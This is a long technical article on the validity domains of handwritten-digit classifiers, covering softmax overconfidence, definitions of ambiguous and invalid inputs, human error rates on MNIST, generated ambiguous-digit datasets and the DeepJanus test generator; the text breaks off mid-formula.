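# Validity domains of learned classifiers: inputs that people find ambiguous or cannot classify

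## What does it mean for an input to be outside a classifier's validity domain?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its validity domain is the set of inputs for which people can fairly require a right answer. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits should get a legible 5 right. A picture of a shoe is outside its validity domain because no digit would be right. The program still returns a digit for the shoe, however, and competent people hesitate or disagree about many images that fall between the legible 5 and the shoe.

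Much of the research on this uses MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible grey levels per pixel, and shows a digit centred in light strokes on a black background. Developers use 60,000 of the images, with their labels, as training data. An automatic procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers for these images mostly match the labels. The other 10,000 images form the test set, which isn't used in training. The share of them that the classifier gets right is its test accuracy. Classifying these digits was already easy a decade ago. The digit experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used a network that got 0.94% of its test images wrong.

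That figure covers only images produced in the same way as the training images, but the classifier accepts any image with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel. There are 256^784 such images, or about 10^1888, and almost none of them show a digit. If each stroke pixel of one particular 5 can take any of the 128 lighter levels, and each background pixel any of the 128 darker ones, the picture gets speckled but the 5 stays visible. There are 128^784 such pictures, or about 10^1652, which is one part in 10^236 of all possible inputs. Other 5s and other digits add too few images to change the proportion meaningfully. Nearly all the remaining inputs are static, and the classifier returns a digit for every one of them.

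### Why every image gets a digit

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. A neural network for digits ends by computing ten raw scores, z_0 to z_9, one per digit. The softmax function then converts them into ten shares:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_9))

The ten shares are all positive and sum to one. This list is the softmax output, and the program's answer is the digit with the largest share. There is no "none of the above", as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) puts it, and the largest share can be arbitrarily close to one however odd the input is. The classifier works as though every input belonged to one of its classes, which is known as the closed-world assumption.

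Softmax output depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so a top share of 99% for the digit 3 can't be read as 99% certainty that the image is a 3. Suppose an image gets a raw score of 8 for 3 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. Since e^8 is about 2981, the share for 3 is 2981/2990, or 99.7%. If all ten scores drop by 50, so that 3 has −42 and the others have −50, the share for 3 is still 99.7%. An image that matches 3 well can therefore produce exactly the same shares as one that matches every digit terribly but 3 the least terribly. Modest differences in the raw scores also produce lopsided shares because the exponential grows fast, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out.

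Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and measured the probability it gave its top class on inputs that were not digits. That probability averaged 91% on random Gaussian noise, 92% on printed letters, 86% on other handwritten characters, and 87% on shrunken black-and-white photographs. Real digits tended to score higher still, so the top probability gives some information about whether an input belongs in the classifier's domain, but it is badly misleading on its own.

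Two years earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had searched for the worst cases. They started from random pixels, altered them at random, kept the images with the highest share for each digit, and repeated. Within 50 rounds they had images for all ten digits with shares of at least 99.99%, none of which resembled a digit. To fix this, they put the fooling images in an eleventh class and retrained the network. The retrained network recognised those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after they had repeated the process many times.

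These are old results on small networks, but the basic problem remains. In his lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tests an MNIST digit classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format. Even with a standard method for estimating the model's uncertainty, some garments get very low uncertainty and some genuine digits get high uncertainty.

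### Programs that can refuse

Ordinary software often handles invalid inputs better than classifiers do. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a function that computes square roots. If someone passes it a negative number, it should stop and report an error, because its author wrote down a precondition that the program can check. An animal classifier's only precondition is that the input must be an array of the right shape. A photograph of a car meets that precondition, so the classifier labels it as an animal without raising an error.

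So a tester who catches a digit classifier calling a scribble a 7 has a problem of interpretation. Is that a fault? Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, proposed the validity domain as a way to decide. On their account, two regions settle the quality of a system: the validity domain, and the region where the system misbehaves. Where the two overlap, there are real deficiencies. Misbehaviour outside the domain does not count. A classifier that misreads a 5 only once the 5 has become unrecognisable, or has turned into something nobody could tell from a 6, passes the check. (They built the idea to study the frontier of behaviours, meaning pairs of similar inputs of which a classifier gets one right and the other wrong.)

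The limits of this domain depend on what people decide the classifier is for, which the 60,000 training images do not determine. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the general point in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that humans always define the task and that it is not inherent to the data. For example, the same photographs could be used for classifying animals or backgrounds, and a picture of an empty beach would be useful only for classifying backgrounds.

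### The strict definition and the broad one

In their 2022 paper, Riccio and Tonella defined a valid input as one that human experts in the domain can recognise, "an input to which a human can confidently assign a label" from the task's list. A person can confidently label a picture of a shoe, but "shoe" is not on a digit classifier's list, so the picture is outside the validity domain. A figure halfway between a 3 and a 5 is also outside, because a person might guess 3 but not confidently. The 2020 paper had already treated such cases this way. One of its examples has the general shape of a 5 with the upper part closed into a circle, so that it could equally be a 9. The paper counts it as outside the domain, along with a figure that resembles no digit at all.

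Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, instead define ambiguous and invalid inputs using P(c|x), the probability that input x belongs to class c. This probability is a property of the problem, independent of any network's softmax output. In a simple domain such as digits, it corresponds to what a fully competent person would think. An input is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c|x) > 0 for more than one class c. It is invalid if it has no true label, so that P(c|x) is zero for every class.

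For a legible 5, P(5|x) = 1 and the probabilities of the other nine digits are zero. For a figure halfway between a 3 and a 5, P(3|x) and P(5|x) might each be 0.5. For a scribble, all ten probabilities are zero, so the whole probability of one must belong to an eleventh outcome, "not a digit", which the list of classes leaves out. A softmax over the ten digits cannot represent this outcome because its ten outputs always sum to one.

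The formal definition needs a cut-off for what counts as plausible, because taken literally it makes a carelessly written 1 ambiguous if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that it is a 7. It also doesn't cover a half-finished stroke that is either a 5 or not a digit at all. If P(5|x) = 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 belongs to "not a digit", only one digit class has nonzero probability, so the stroke is neither ambiguous nor invalid under the definition, although a careful reader would hesitate over it. Requiring a confident label handles this case better.

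The bigger difference is over the halfway figure, which Riccio and Tonella put outside the domain. Weiss and colleagues describe a "valid input space" that includes ambiguous inputs as a strip between the classes. Tonella is an author of both papers, which appeared in the same year, so the two positions don't represent rival schools of thought. Under the strict definition, an input is valid only if competent people can confidently give it one class of the task, which excludes ambiguous digits. Under the broad definition, an input is valid if at least one class of the task applies to it, which includes them.

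There is a decent argument for both the strict and the broad definition. If P(3|x) and P(5|x) are both 0.5, no classifier can be right on such figures more than half the time. In general, the best achievable accuracy on an input is the largest of its P(c|x). A tester learns nothing about the program by counting those unavoidable misses against it, which favours the strict definition. But suppose the classifier labels the halfway figure an 8, which nobody thinks it is. Under the broad definition this is a plain error, because only 3 and 5 are acceptable answers. Under the strict definition it doesn't count, because the input was out of bounds, and that seems a real loss. The strict definition suits a test in which only one answer is right, but the broad one is more useful to the tester when a system may return two candidates or calibrated probabilities.

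In practice, the distinction between the strict and broad definitions is not always clear. When Riccio and Tonella had crowdworkers judge generated images, each worker chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit", and an image counted as valid if both of its judges chose some digit. An image that one judge called a 3 and the other a 5 would apparently pass. The survey therefore applied something closer to the broad definition than to the strict one stated in the paper. More recently, *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), which Riccio and Tonella co-wrote, restated the 2022 definition without the word "confidently", which had excluded ambiguous digits.

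*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses a narrower test. Two assessors saw each generated image along with its starting class and answered yes or no to whether the image was a valid example of that class. An image that started as a 5 and became a clear 6 is valid under both the strict and the broad definition but fails this test. Percentages of "valid" images from different papers may therefore not be comparable, because the judges may have answered different questions.

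### Limits that do not ask what people can read

For image tasks, the validity domain is usually limited to inputs that people can recognise. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) treats validity as more than correct format and gives visual recognisability as its example. Some researchers dispute whether human recognition is the right criterion, and there are at least two alternatives.

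One possible boundary of the validity domain is the edge of the training distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if the training data represented it poorly, whether or not people can recognize it. Weiss and colleagues note that Dola and colleagues, who built an early program for checking test inputs, call an input invalid on this ground even when it clearly belongs to one class. This definition is practical because a program can estimate distance from the training data without asking anybody. It is also somewhat fair not to blame a classifier for errors on a kind of image it was never trained on.

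Users often care about images that are unfamiliar to the classifier but readable to people. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the standard weakness of learned models as doing well under the conditions they were trained in and much worse when those conditions change. If the validity domain ended at the edge of the training data, this main weakness would no longer count as a failure. Distance is also a poor measure of whether people can read an image. *TestifAI* (2026), which describes a testing tool that alters images in controlled ways, uses statistical distance from the unaltered images as a proxy for validity, and reports that people can identify some images but not others at the same distance.

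The other way to define a validity domain is to write down the operating conditions. In a 2020 study, Riccio and Tonella tested a self-driving car in a simulator as well as a digit classifier. For the car, they used the design guidelines for American highways instead of asking people whether a road looked drivable. The guidelines recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car, so a road with a tighter bend was outside the validity domain. Anyone can check this limit, and it is set before testing starts. A similar statement for handwriting could specify black ink, white paper, one digit per printed box and a scanning resolution. But it would still have to require "a legible digit", and people would have to judge what is legible.

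### Five images

The properties discussed so far are easy to confuse because an image of a shoe has most of the undesirable ones. Suppose a classifier trained on MNIST is used to read handwritten digits in the boxes of a scanned form. An input is realistic if it could plausibly appear in one of those boxes.

| Image | Recognisable as one digit? | Ambiguous? | Invalid (no class applies)? | Out-of-distribution? | Realistic? | Inside the validity domain? |
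|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 5 on black | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clear 5 on grey | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A figure between 3 and 5 | No | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Broad definition only |
| A scribble | No | No | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| A shoe | No (recognisable as a shoe) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The second row shows how human judgment can differ from similarity to the training data. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so a digit on a grey background is unlike the dataset, but the grey makes no difference to a human reader. Riccio and Tonella found that people mostly accepted generated digits whose backgrounds were not fully black, while programs that test validity by similarity to the training data rejected many of them. A written specification could include or exclude this image, depending on whether it mentions tinted paper.

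The third row shows the reverse case, since an ambiguous figure can be entirely familiar. People do write ambiguous digits, and the MNIST test set contains a few. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same difference between ambiguity and unfamiliarity with a toy problem, in which a network has to tell apart two crescent-shaped clouds of points. A measure of ambiguity between the two classes flagged mistakes near the boundary but gave low uncertainty to points far outside both clouds. A measure of distance from the training data flagged the faraway points but underestimated the uncertainty near the boundary.

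The scribble and the shoe are both invalid, although the scribble is a realistic input, since people cross things out on forms, where a shoe is unlikely to appear. The table has no example of an input that is valid but unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella give one in a footnote, where they note that a digitally altered picture of a dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. The shoe is invalid only because it fits none of the classifier's classes, and the same picture would belong in the first row if the classifier sorted clothing.

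The four lower rows are worth keeping apart, although plenty of software more or less lumps them together as "difficult inputs". Weiss and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for a type of cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has an implant, and the training data included hardly any implants, the image is out-of-distribution. A human expert can read it, and the expert's label can be used in the next round of training. If the image is of a familiar kind but does not show enough to settle the question, it is ambiguous. No expert will do better with it, so the program should return a probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests. If somebody has loaded a picture that is not an ultrasound image, the program should raise an alert and give no probability of cancer.

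## Which handwritten digits do people find ambiguous or unreadable?

Most ambiguous digits differ from another digit by one stroke. An open 4 has two uprights and a crossbar, and if the uprights lean together until they touch, it has the loop and tail of a 9. A 7 with a very short top bar looks like a 1, and a 1 with a long flag looks like a 7. A 3 and a 5 have the same lower half, a bowl open to the left. They differ mainly in the stroke that leads down to the bowl, which is on the right in a 3 and on the left in a 5. If the pen skips there, or the stroke is drawn down the middle, readers can't tell from the rest of the figure which digit it is.

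*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) collects the MNIST test images that at least one of four leading classifiers misclassified. Keysers judged that for some of them, nobody could tell from the image alone whether the digit was a 3 or a 5, a 4 or a 9, or an 8 or a 9. If that is right, P(c|x) is split between two digits for those images, and a classifier would need some luck to match all 10,000 labels.

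Programs confuse pairs of digits similar to those that people confuse, though not exactly the same ones. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), on the electronic reading of ballot papers, gives 1 and 7 as an easily confused pair, and criticizes most work on digit recognition for not publishing which digits get confused with which. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (2021) describes a model that read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes. Its developers checked 3,000 images by hand and found 131 misreadings. The model often confused 1 with 4, which share a leaning stem, and 2 with 8, which share a swooping loop at the top. Many other errors came from extra strokes added to correct a mistake, or from codes that people couldn't read either.

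Some of the model's apparent misreadings were the human transcriber's mistakes. In one case, the transcriber read a code as 533, and the model correctly read 555. The "hat" of each 5 was shifted up and to the right, which is easy to miss without knowing the collection. A digit that is ambiguous to a newcomer can therefore be clear to somebody who has seen a few hundred similar codes. Both definitions of validity rely on the judgment of competent people, and for old handwriting, competence apparently includes some practice with the material.

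Other digits become unreadable after they are written. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), describe an early test set of 2,007 digits from American zip codes. A program had cut each zip code into single digits, and it sometimes included stray ink or left out a vital part of the digit. This damaged about 2% of the test images. Some were unrecognisable and therefore invalid, while others looked like a different digit. For example, the upright part of a 7 looks like a 1 on its own, but the image is still labelled 7. Wang (2013), in *Two Novel Learning-Based Criteria and Methods Based on Multiple Classifiers for Rejecting*, adds pen-tip width, cursive writing and poor scanners to the causes of misreading.

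MNIST images also leave out the context that helps people read digits on real forms. Somebody reading a whole zip code can see whether the writer closes the tops of other 4s. An MNIST image shows only one digit, which the dataset's makers scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then centred. Scaling removes the digit's original size, which can matter a lot. LeCun and colleagues point out that a broken piece of a character, scaled up on its own, may be hard to tell from a real character.

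### How often people misread MNIST

The usual figure for human error on MNIST is 0.2%, which would be 20 of the 10,000 test images, but there is little evidence for it. LeCun and colleagues, who created the dataset, call it "our estimate" and don't say how many people read how many digits. Keysers repeats the figure but warns that nobody had measured human error on the whole test set, and nobody seems to have done so since.

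People did noticeably worse on related collections. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites a human error rate above 1.5% for digits from NIST, the American standards institute whose collections MNIST draws on. Its authors then tested themselves on EMNIST, a newer and larger dataset of NIST characters, and still got more than 1.5% wrong after a few days of practice. The encyclopedia article *MNIST database* mentions two people whose error rate averaged 2.5% on a set of postal digits. At these error rates, people would misread at least 150 MNIST test images.

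None of these numbers applies directly to MNIST. The EMNIST readers were a few researchers testing themselves, and they remark that EMNIST images, unlike MNIST images, look more like assorted shapes than handwritten digits. The postal digits may have included badly cut ones. But every figure based on some kind of test is several times the 0.2% estimate, so 0.2% looks optimistic for an ordinary person clicking through thousands of digits. It could still be about right for careful readers who take their time.

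Some of the difficulty comes from who wrote the digits. NIST had one collection written by paid census workers and another by high-school students, whom LeCun and colleagues call "uncooperative". In a NIST competition, entrants trained on the census digits and were tested on the students' digits. Those with error rates below 1% on the census digits did much worse on the students' digits, some of which were very ambiguous. LeCun and colleagues then mixed the two collections to make MNIST, so its training and test sets each contain both kinds of handwriting.

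An "error" in these counts means only that a person's answer differed from the label. The reader may have been careless or the image may be ambiguous, but the label can also be wrong. Keysers gives an example from the eight test images that all four classifiers misclassified. The image is labeled 9, so a program that outputs 9 is scored as correct, but Keysers would prefer one that outputs 4. Such a label might still match what the writer intended, since someone can mean to write a 9 but leave the loop open, producing an image that should not be labeled 9.

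Wrong labels in MNIST seem to be rare, although there is little evidence. The *MNIST database* article reports "at least 4", but that count does not come from a full audit. Even four matter because current classifiers make so few errors. If a classifier gets 20 test images wrong, four wrong labels could account for a fifth of its errors.

### The 300 least certain images

A complete search for ambiguous digits would require several people to look at all 10,000 test images. Weiss and colleagues took a shortcut and used an off-the-shelf classifier to narrow the field. They ranked the images by the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how widely the shares are spread over the digits:

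H = −(p_0 log p_0 + p_1 log p_1 + … + p_9 log p_9)

Entropy is zero when one digit has the whole share and highest when all ten digits have equal shares. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and an even split between two digits has an entropy of one bit.

Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images, 3% of the test set, for which the classifier's predictions had the highest entropy. They judged 18 to be potentially ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly so. The other 282 included invalid images and ordinary, readable digits that the classifier had failed to label with confidence. High entropy in this classifier's predictions therefore usually had a cause other than ambiguity.

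Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of 18 images is subjective, and it isn't a count of all the ambiguous digits in MNIST. The search would have missed any ambiguous digit for which the classifier strongly favored one class. This could easily happen, because each MNIST training image has a single label, which trains a classifier to favor one class even when the digit is ambiguous. Still, a person who did no better than a coin toss on all 18 would add only about nine errors, or 0.09%, to their score.

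### Digits made to divide people

Eighteen images are too few for studying how people disagree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore generated thousands of new ones and collected people's answers. They thought images on the boundary between two digits for a neural network might also be on the boundary for people.

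Wei and colleagues generated the images with a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the random noise added to MNIST digits. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, here over 50 steps, until something like a handwritten digit appears. At each step, they also adjusted the pixels slightly to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far a classifier's answer is from the one they wanted. The diffusion model kept the result looking like handwriting. When they adjusted the pixels without it, the images were so noisy that people's answers were nearly random.

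They used two losses. The first, uncertainty guidance, makes one classifier undecided between two digits:

L = H(p_1, q_1)

Here p_1 is the classifier's softmax output, q_1 is the target, and H is the cross-entropy between them. If the two digits are 3 and 7, the target gives each a probability of one half, and the loss is −½ ln p_1(3) − ½ ln p_1(7). A clear 3 that the classifier gives a probability of 0.98 for 3 and 0.01 for 7 has a loss of 2.31. An image given 0.5 for each digit has the lowest possible loss, 0.69.

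The second, controversial guidance, sets two classifiers against each other:

L = H(p_1, q_1) + H(p_2, q_2)

The loss is low only if the first classifier confidently predicts a 3 and the second confidently predicts a 7. Wei and colleagues chose from five classifiers with MNIST test accuracies from 92.7% to 98.9%. They made 10,000 images with each kind of guidance.

Before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to keep out images that weren't digits. They showed an earlier batch of generated images to 400 people with the question "Is this image a digit?" and discarded the answers of 124 who did badly on check questions. They then trained a small network to predict the share of people who would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real shares, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order and a value around 0 means that their orders are unrelated. They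 used this network to steer the generation and kept only images with a predicted share above one half.

In the main experiment, 400 participants each saw 500 images online and named the digit in each by choosing one of ten buttons, with no time limit. Ten of the 500 were check trials. Wei and colleagues removed the 154 participants who got less than 70% of these right, which left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images in the dataset they named variMNIST. More than a third of the participants failed the check, which suggests a lot of careless clicking. Some careless answers probably remain, since a person could get three of the ten check trials wrong and stay in.

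Wei and colleagues sorted the images by how participants had answered. An image is a success if the two target digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. If they reached 80% together but one received less than 10%, the image is a case of bias, because most participants chose the same target. If they received less than 80% together, it is a failure.

The formula for entropy is the same for human answers as for softmax output, but uses the share of viewers who chose each digit instead of the classifier's output for that digit. If six of ten viewers choose one digit and four choose another, the entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. The table gives this and other made-up cases for an image with 4 and 9 as its targets.

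| Answers of ten viewers | Outcome | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Six say 4, four say 9 | Success | 0.97 |
| Nine say 4, one says 9 | Success | 0.47 |
| All ten say 4 | Bias | 0 |
| Five say 4, two say 9, three say 7 | Failure | 1.49 |
| All ten say 7 | Failure | 0 |
| One viewer for each digit | Failure | 3.32 |

The second row shows that the criterion for success is fairly generous, since one dissenter in ten is enough. The criterion is even easier to meet in the real data, which have 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or slightly under six per image. With six viewers, one person is 17% of the total, so one accidental answer can turn a case of bias into a success. The smallest possible disagreement among six people, five against one, has an entropy of 0.65 bits, and the largest, six different answers, has 2.58 bits. The entropy for one variMNIST image is therefore a rough estimate,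 although averages over thousands of images should be much more reliable.

On average, successes and cases of bias together made up close to 80% of the images, so people mostly saw one or both of the intended digits. About half of the images had an entropy near zero, meaning that people almost all gave the same answer. An image on a network's decision boundary is therefore often a clear digit to people, much as Weiss and colleagues found with their 300 images. People also took longer on images they disagreed about, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between entropy and response time, which is some evidence that the disagreement reflects real difficulty and not only careless answers.

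The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People often confuse 1 with 7 and 4 with 9, whereas it is hard to imagine a figure halfway between a 1 and an 8 that still looks like handwriting. The classifier also mattered. People chose the intended digit nearly 60% of the time when one of the two best networks was used to steer the image towards it, compared with about 20% for logistic regression, the weakest classifier.

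### Whether people's disagreement is predictable

Wei and colleagues next trained the classifiers further on an equal mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and variMNIST images with people's answers. For one network, VGG, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Before this training, its uncertainty barely predicted which of these images would divide people. The initial correlation may be low partly because the guidance used to create the images had already pushed classifiers towards fixed answers. The correlation after training is impressive, given that each human entropy comes from about six answers.

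The extra training also made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting the answers people gave. Training them further on one participant's answers added about 5 points for that participant. This further training helped for 241 of the 246 people, and most of the gain came from images with high entropy. So part of the disagreement arises because some people consistently draw the line between two digits in a different place from others.

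A laboratory follow-up tested this directly with 18 people. Wei and colleagues fitted a network to each person, then used pairs of these networks to generate images that one person should read as one digit and their partner as another. Compared with variMNIST images, the new images made the pairs disagree only 3 percentage points more often. When a pair did disagree, however, the two people gave the answers intended for them, rather than the reverse, 12 points more often. These effects are modest and come from a few hundred answers per person, but they complicate any standard based on what people in general can read.

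### Ambiguous or unreadable?

The variMNIST participants had to choose a digit even when they saw a meaningless scribble, so their answers can't cleanly separate ambiguous images from unreadable ones. A six-to-four split between 4 and 9 suggests an ambiguous image, and answers spread across many digits suggest an unreadable one, but the cases in between are hard to interpret. The entropy of the answers can also be low for an image that isn't a digit. For example, ten participants might all answer 1 for a stray vertical line, even though they would have said it was just a line if asked.

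The earlier screening reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it relied on a network's predictions. An image passes the threshold of one half even if the network predicts that four people in ten will say it isn't a digit. Screening also can't fix a second problem, which is that six people who are certain of a 4 and four who are certain of a 9 give the same entropy as ten people who are all torn between the two. The strict definition depends on confident answers, so it would help to know how confident each person was.

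Letting people reject or skip an image would help separate ambiguous digits from invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella's crowdworkers could answer "not a handwritten digit". *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019) describes a program that shows people MNIST digits at reduced resolution, lets them skip images, and records the skip rate separately from the error rate. With such an option, a split between 4 and 9 with no skips would indicate an ambiguous digit, and nearly all skips would indicate an invalid one. A half-finished stroke that is either a 5 or nothing would get a mixture of 5s and skips, and the formal definition of ambiguity has trouble with this case.

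### Making ambiguous digits without human judges

People's answers are expensive to collect, and researchers need thousands of ambiguous digits to test software meant to recognise them in use. Two groups have generated such digits with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original.

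If the list has two numbers, each image becomes a point on a flat map. The space of all such points is the latent space, and similar images tend to lie close together in it. The decoder can also turn an empty spot on the map into an image that nobody drew. Decoding points along a straight line from a 3 to a 5 produces a series of figures that gradually change from one into the other, and those near the middle may be ambiguous.

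Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, used this method to make a dataset called Ambiguous-MNIST. They encoded two MNIST digits, blended the encodings and decoded the result. To label each image, they averaged the softmax outputs of several ordinary MNIST classifiers and drew several labels at random from the averaged probabilities, so an image with 60% for 4 and 40% for 9 would usually get some of each. They removed junk images by filtering out those on which the classifiers disagreed strongly. They also balanced the set to cover a wide range of entropies. The final dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

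Weiss and colleagues raise two objections to this. First, choosing images using a classifier's uncertainty and then testing programs that measure uncertainty on them is circular, because the images may be unusually easy or hard for programs similar to the filter. Second, on a map with all ten digits, the line between two digits can run through a third. In one of their examples, the line from 0 to 7 passes through the 4s, so the halfway image is a clear 4.

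Their own generator, AmbiGuess, avoids both problems. It works in five steps:

1. Pick two digits, say 3 and 5, and train an autoencoder on images of those two only, so that no third digit can lie between them. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair to get more variety.
2. Force the two digits into separate clusters. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's points from points drawn at random from two round clouds, for example one centred on (−3, 0) for the 3s and one on (3, 0) for the 5s, each with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder meanwhile learns to fool the discriminator, which it can do only by placing the 3s in the first cloud and the 5s in the second. Hardly any real digits then lie near (0, 0).
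3. Check that the training worked. The discriminator should be right only 40% to 60% of the time about which points came from the encoder, which is close to guessing. It should also give the higher probability to the correct digit for more than 90% of ordinary images. Discard any autoencoder that fails either check.
4. Draw points from the gap between the clusters. A grid divides the gap into cells, and the program ignores cells whose centre clearly belongs to one digit. It draws more points from cells where a small move changes the decoded image a lot, which avoids thousands of near-copies.
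5. Decode each point and give the image a probabilistic label. The discriminator provides one score for 3 and one for 5, and the program rescales them to sum to one. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 would become 60% for 3 and 40% for 5.

For the test set, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two probabilities differed by 0.25 or less, so the most uneven label possible is 62.5% to 37.5%. For the training set, they allowed a difference of up to 0.4. The dataset has 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

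To check the images, Weiss and colleagues ran classifiers of four designs on them and averaged the results. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first choice. Top-2 accuracy counts an image as correct if the correct digit is among the first two choices. Top-pair accuracy, which they introduced, requires the first two choices to be the two digits that the image is meant to combine. A random guess would get the right pair once in 45 tries on average.

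| Test images | Classifiers' training data | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess | Ordinary and ambiguous digits | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| AmbiGuess | Ordinary digits only | 42% | 64% | 32% |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Ordinary and ambiguous digits | 72% | 91% | Not available |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Ordinary digits only | 65% | 85% | Not available |

In the first row, the classifiers narrow nearly every image down to the right two digits and then choose between them about as well as chance, as one would hope for ambiguous digits. On Ambiguous-MNIST, their first choice is right more often, so its images are less ambiguous on this measure. Weiss and colleagues couldn't calculate top-pair accuracy for it because 37% of its images have only one digit in their labels. Some of those images may still be slightly ambiguous. If a program draws five labels for a figure with probabilities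 of 90% and 10% for two digits, all five will name the more likely digit 59% of the time. But such a figure isn't very ambiguous, so the criticism of Ambiguous-MNIST mostly stands.

In the second row, classifiers trained only on real handwriting found the intended pair in just 32% of AmbiGuess images. Weiss and colleagues expected a drop because generated images are out-of-distribution for these classifiers, and they added ambiguous images to the training data to remove that effect. The 95% reached with that training shows that a classifier can learn which images AmbiGuess treats as "between 3 and 5", but people might not see the same two digits. With ordinary training, top-2 accuracy is higher on Ambiguous-MNIST (85%) than on AmbiGuess (64%). This comparison isn't neutral either, because the Ambiguous-MNIST labels came from classifiers trained on ordinary digits.

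Only Weiss and colleagues judged the AmbiGuess images. They looked through 300 chosen at random and considered few of them bad. The good ones include an 8 that can also be read as a 3, and a figure in which the top bar of a 7 merges with a 0. Most people would see a plain 0 in one of the bad ones, but a barely visible slanted line led the discriminator to give a high probability to 1. Another is meant to be between 1 and 4. Someone who knows to look for both digits can find them, but Weiss and colleagues admit that the image may seem invalid to some people. They left a proper experiment with human judges to future work.

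## Does a good digit classifier fail only where people also fail?

Every classifier will misread a handwritten 5 that is distorted enough. The important question is whether people can still read the 5 when the classifier starts to fail. In 2020, Riccio and Tonella proposed a standard that a classifier passes if its first failures all lie outside the validity domain.

Riccio and Tonella's opening example uses two 5s from MNIST and two classifiers, one good and one poor, that both classify the originals correctly. The poor classifier fails after slight changes, when both figures are still obvious 5s. The good one fails only after larger changes, when one figure could be a 9 and the other resembles no digit. If this were typical, a good classifier would fail only where people also fail. To test this, they wrote DeepJanus, a program that collects many such failures, and asked people to read them.

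### How DeepJanus finds failures

DeepJanus searches for the frontier of behaviours, where the classifier gets one of two similar images right and the other wrong. It changes the shape of the pen stroke rather than individual pixels. An existing program first converts the image to pure black and white, removes specks and traces the digit's outline as a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and two control points that pull the line towards them. Moving one point bends the outline smoothly, so the changed digits still look fairly like handwriting after a second program turns them back into pixels.

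The search is an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a population and keeps the best results:

1. Take 100 test images of one digit that the classifier gets right. Copy each image twice and move a point in one of the copies, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Select promising pairs, choose one image in each, and shift one of its points by a small random amount. Try again if the new image is identical to its parent or its partner.
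3. Run the classifier on both images and score the pair with two fitness functions.
4. Put pairs that lie on the frontier into an archive if they differ enough from the pairs already there.
5. Keep the best pairs for the next round. A pair is worse than another if it does no better on either function and worse on at least one. Replace some pairs with new ones made from starting digits that haven't yet contributed to the archive.
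6. Stop after 4,000 rounds and return the archive.

DeepJanus tries to make the first fitness function as large as possible:

f₁(x) = spars(x, A) − k · dist(m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two images in pair x, dist is the Euclidean distance between their pixels, and the sparseness, spars(x, A), is the distance from x to the nearest pair in the archive A. For digits, Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.1, so distance from the archive affects the score much more than similarity within the pair. A pair 5 units from the archive whose images are 2 units apart scores 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, while a pair 4 units from the archive whose images are only 0.5 units apart scores 4 − 0.05 = 3.95. Without the sparseness term, early runs got stuck in a tiny part of the frontier.

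The program tries to make the second function as small as possible:

f₂(x) = eval(m₁) · eval(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

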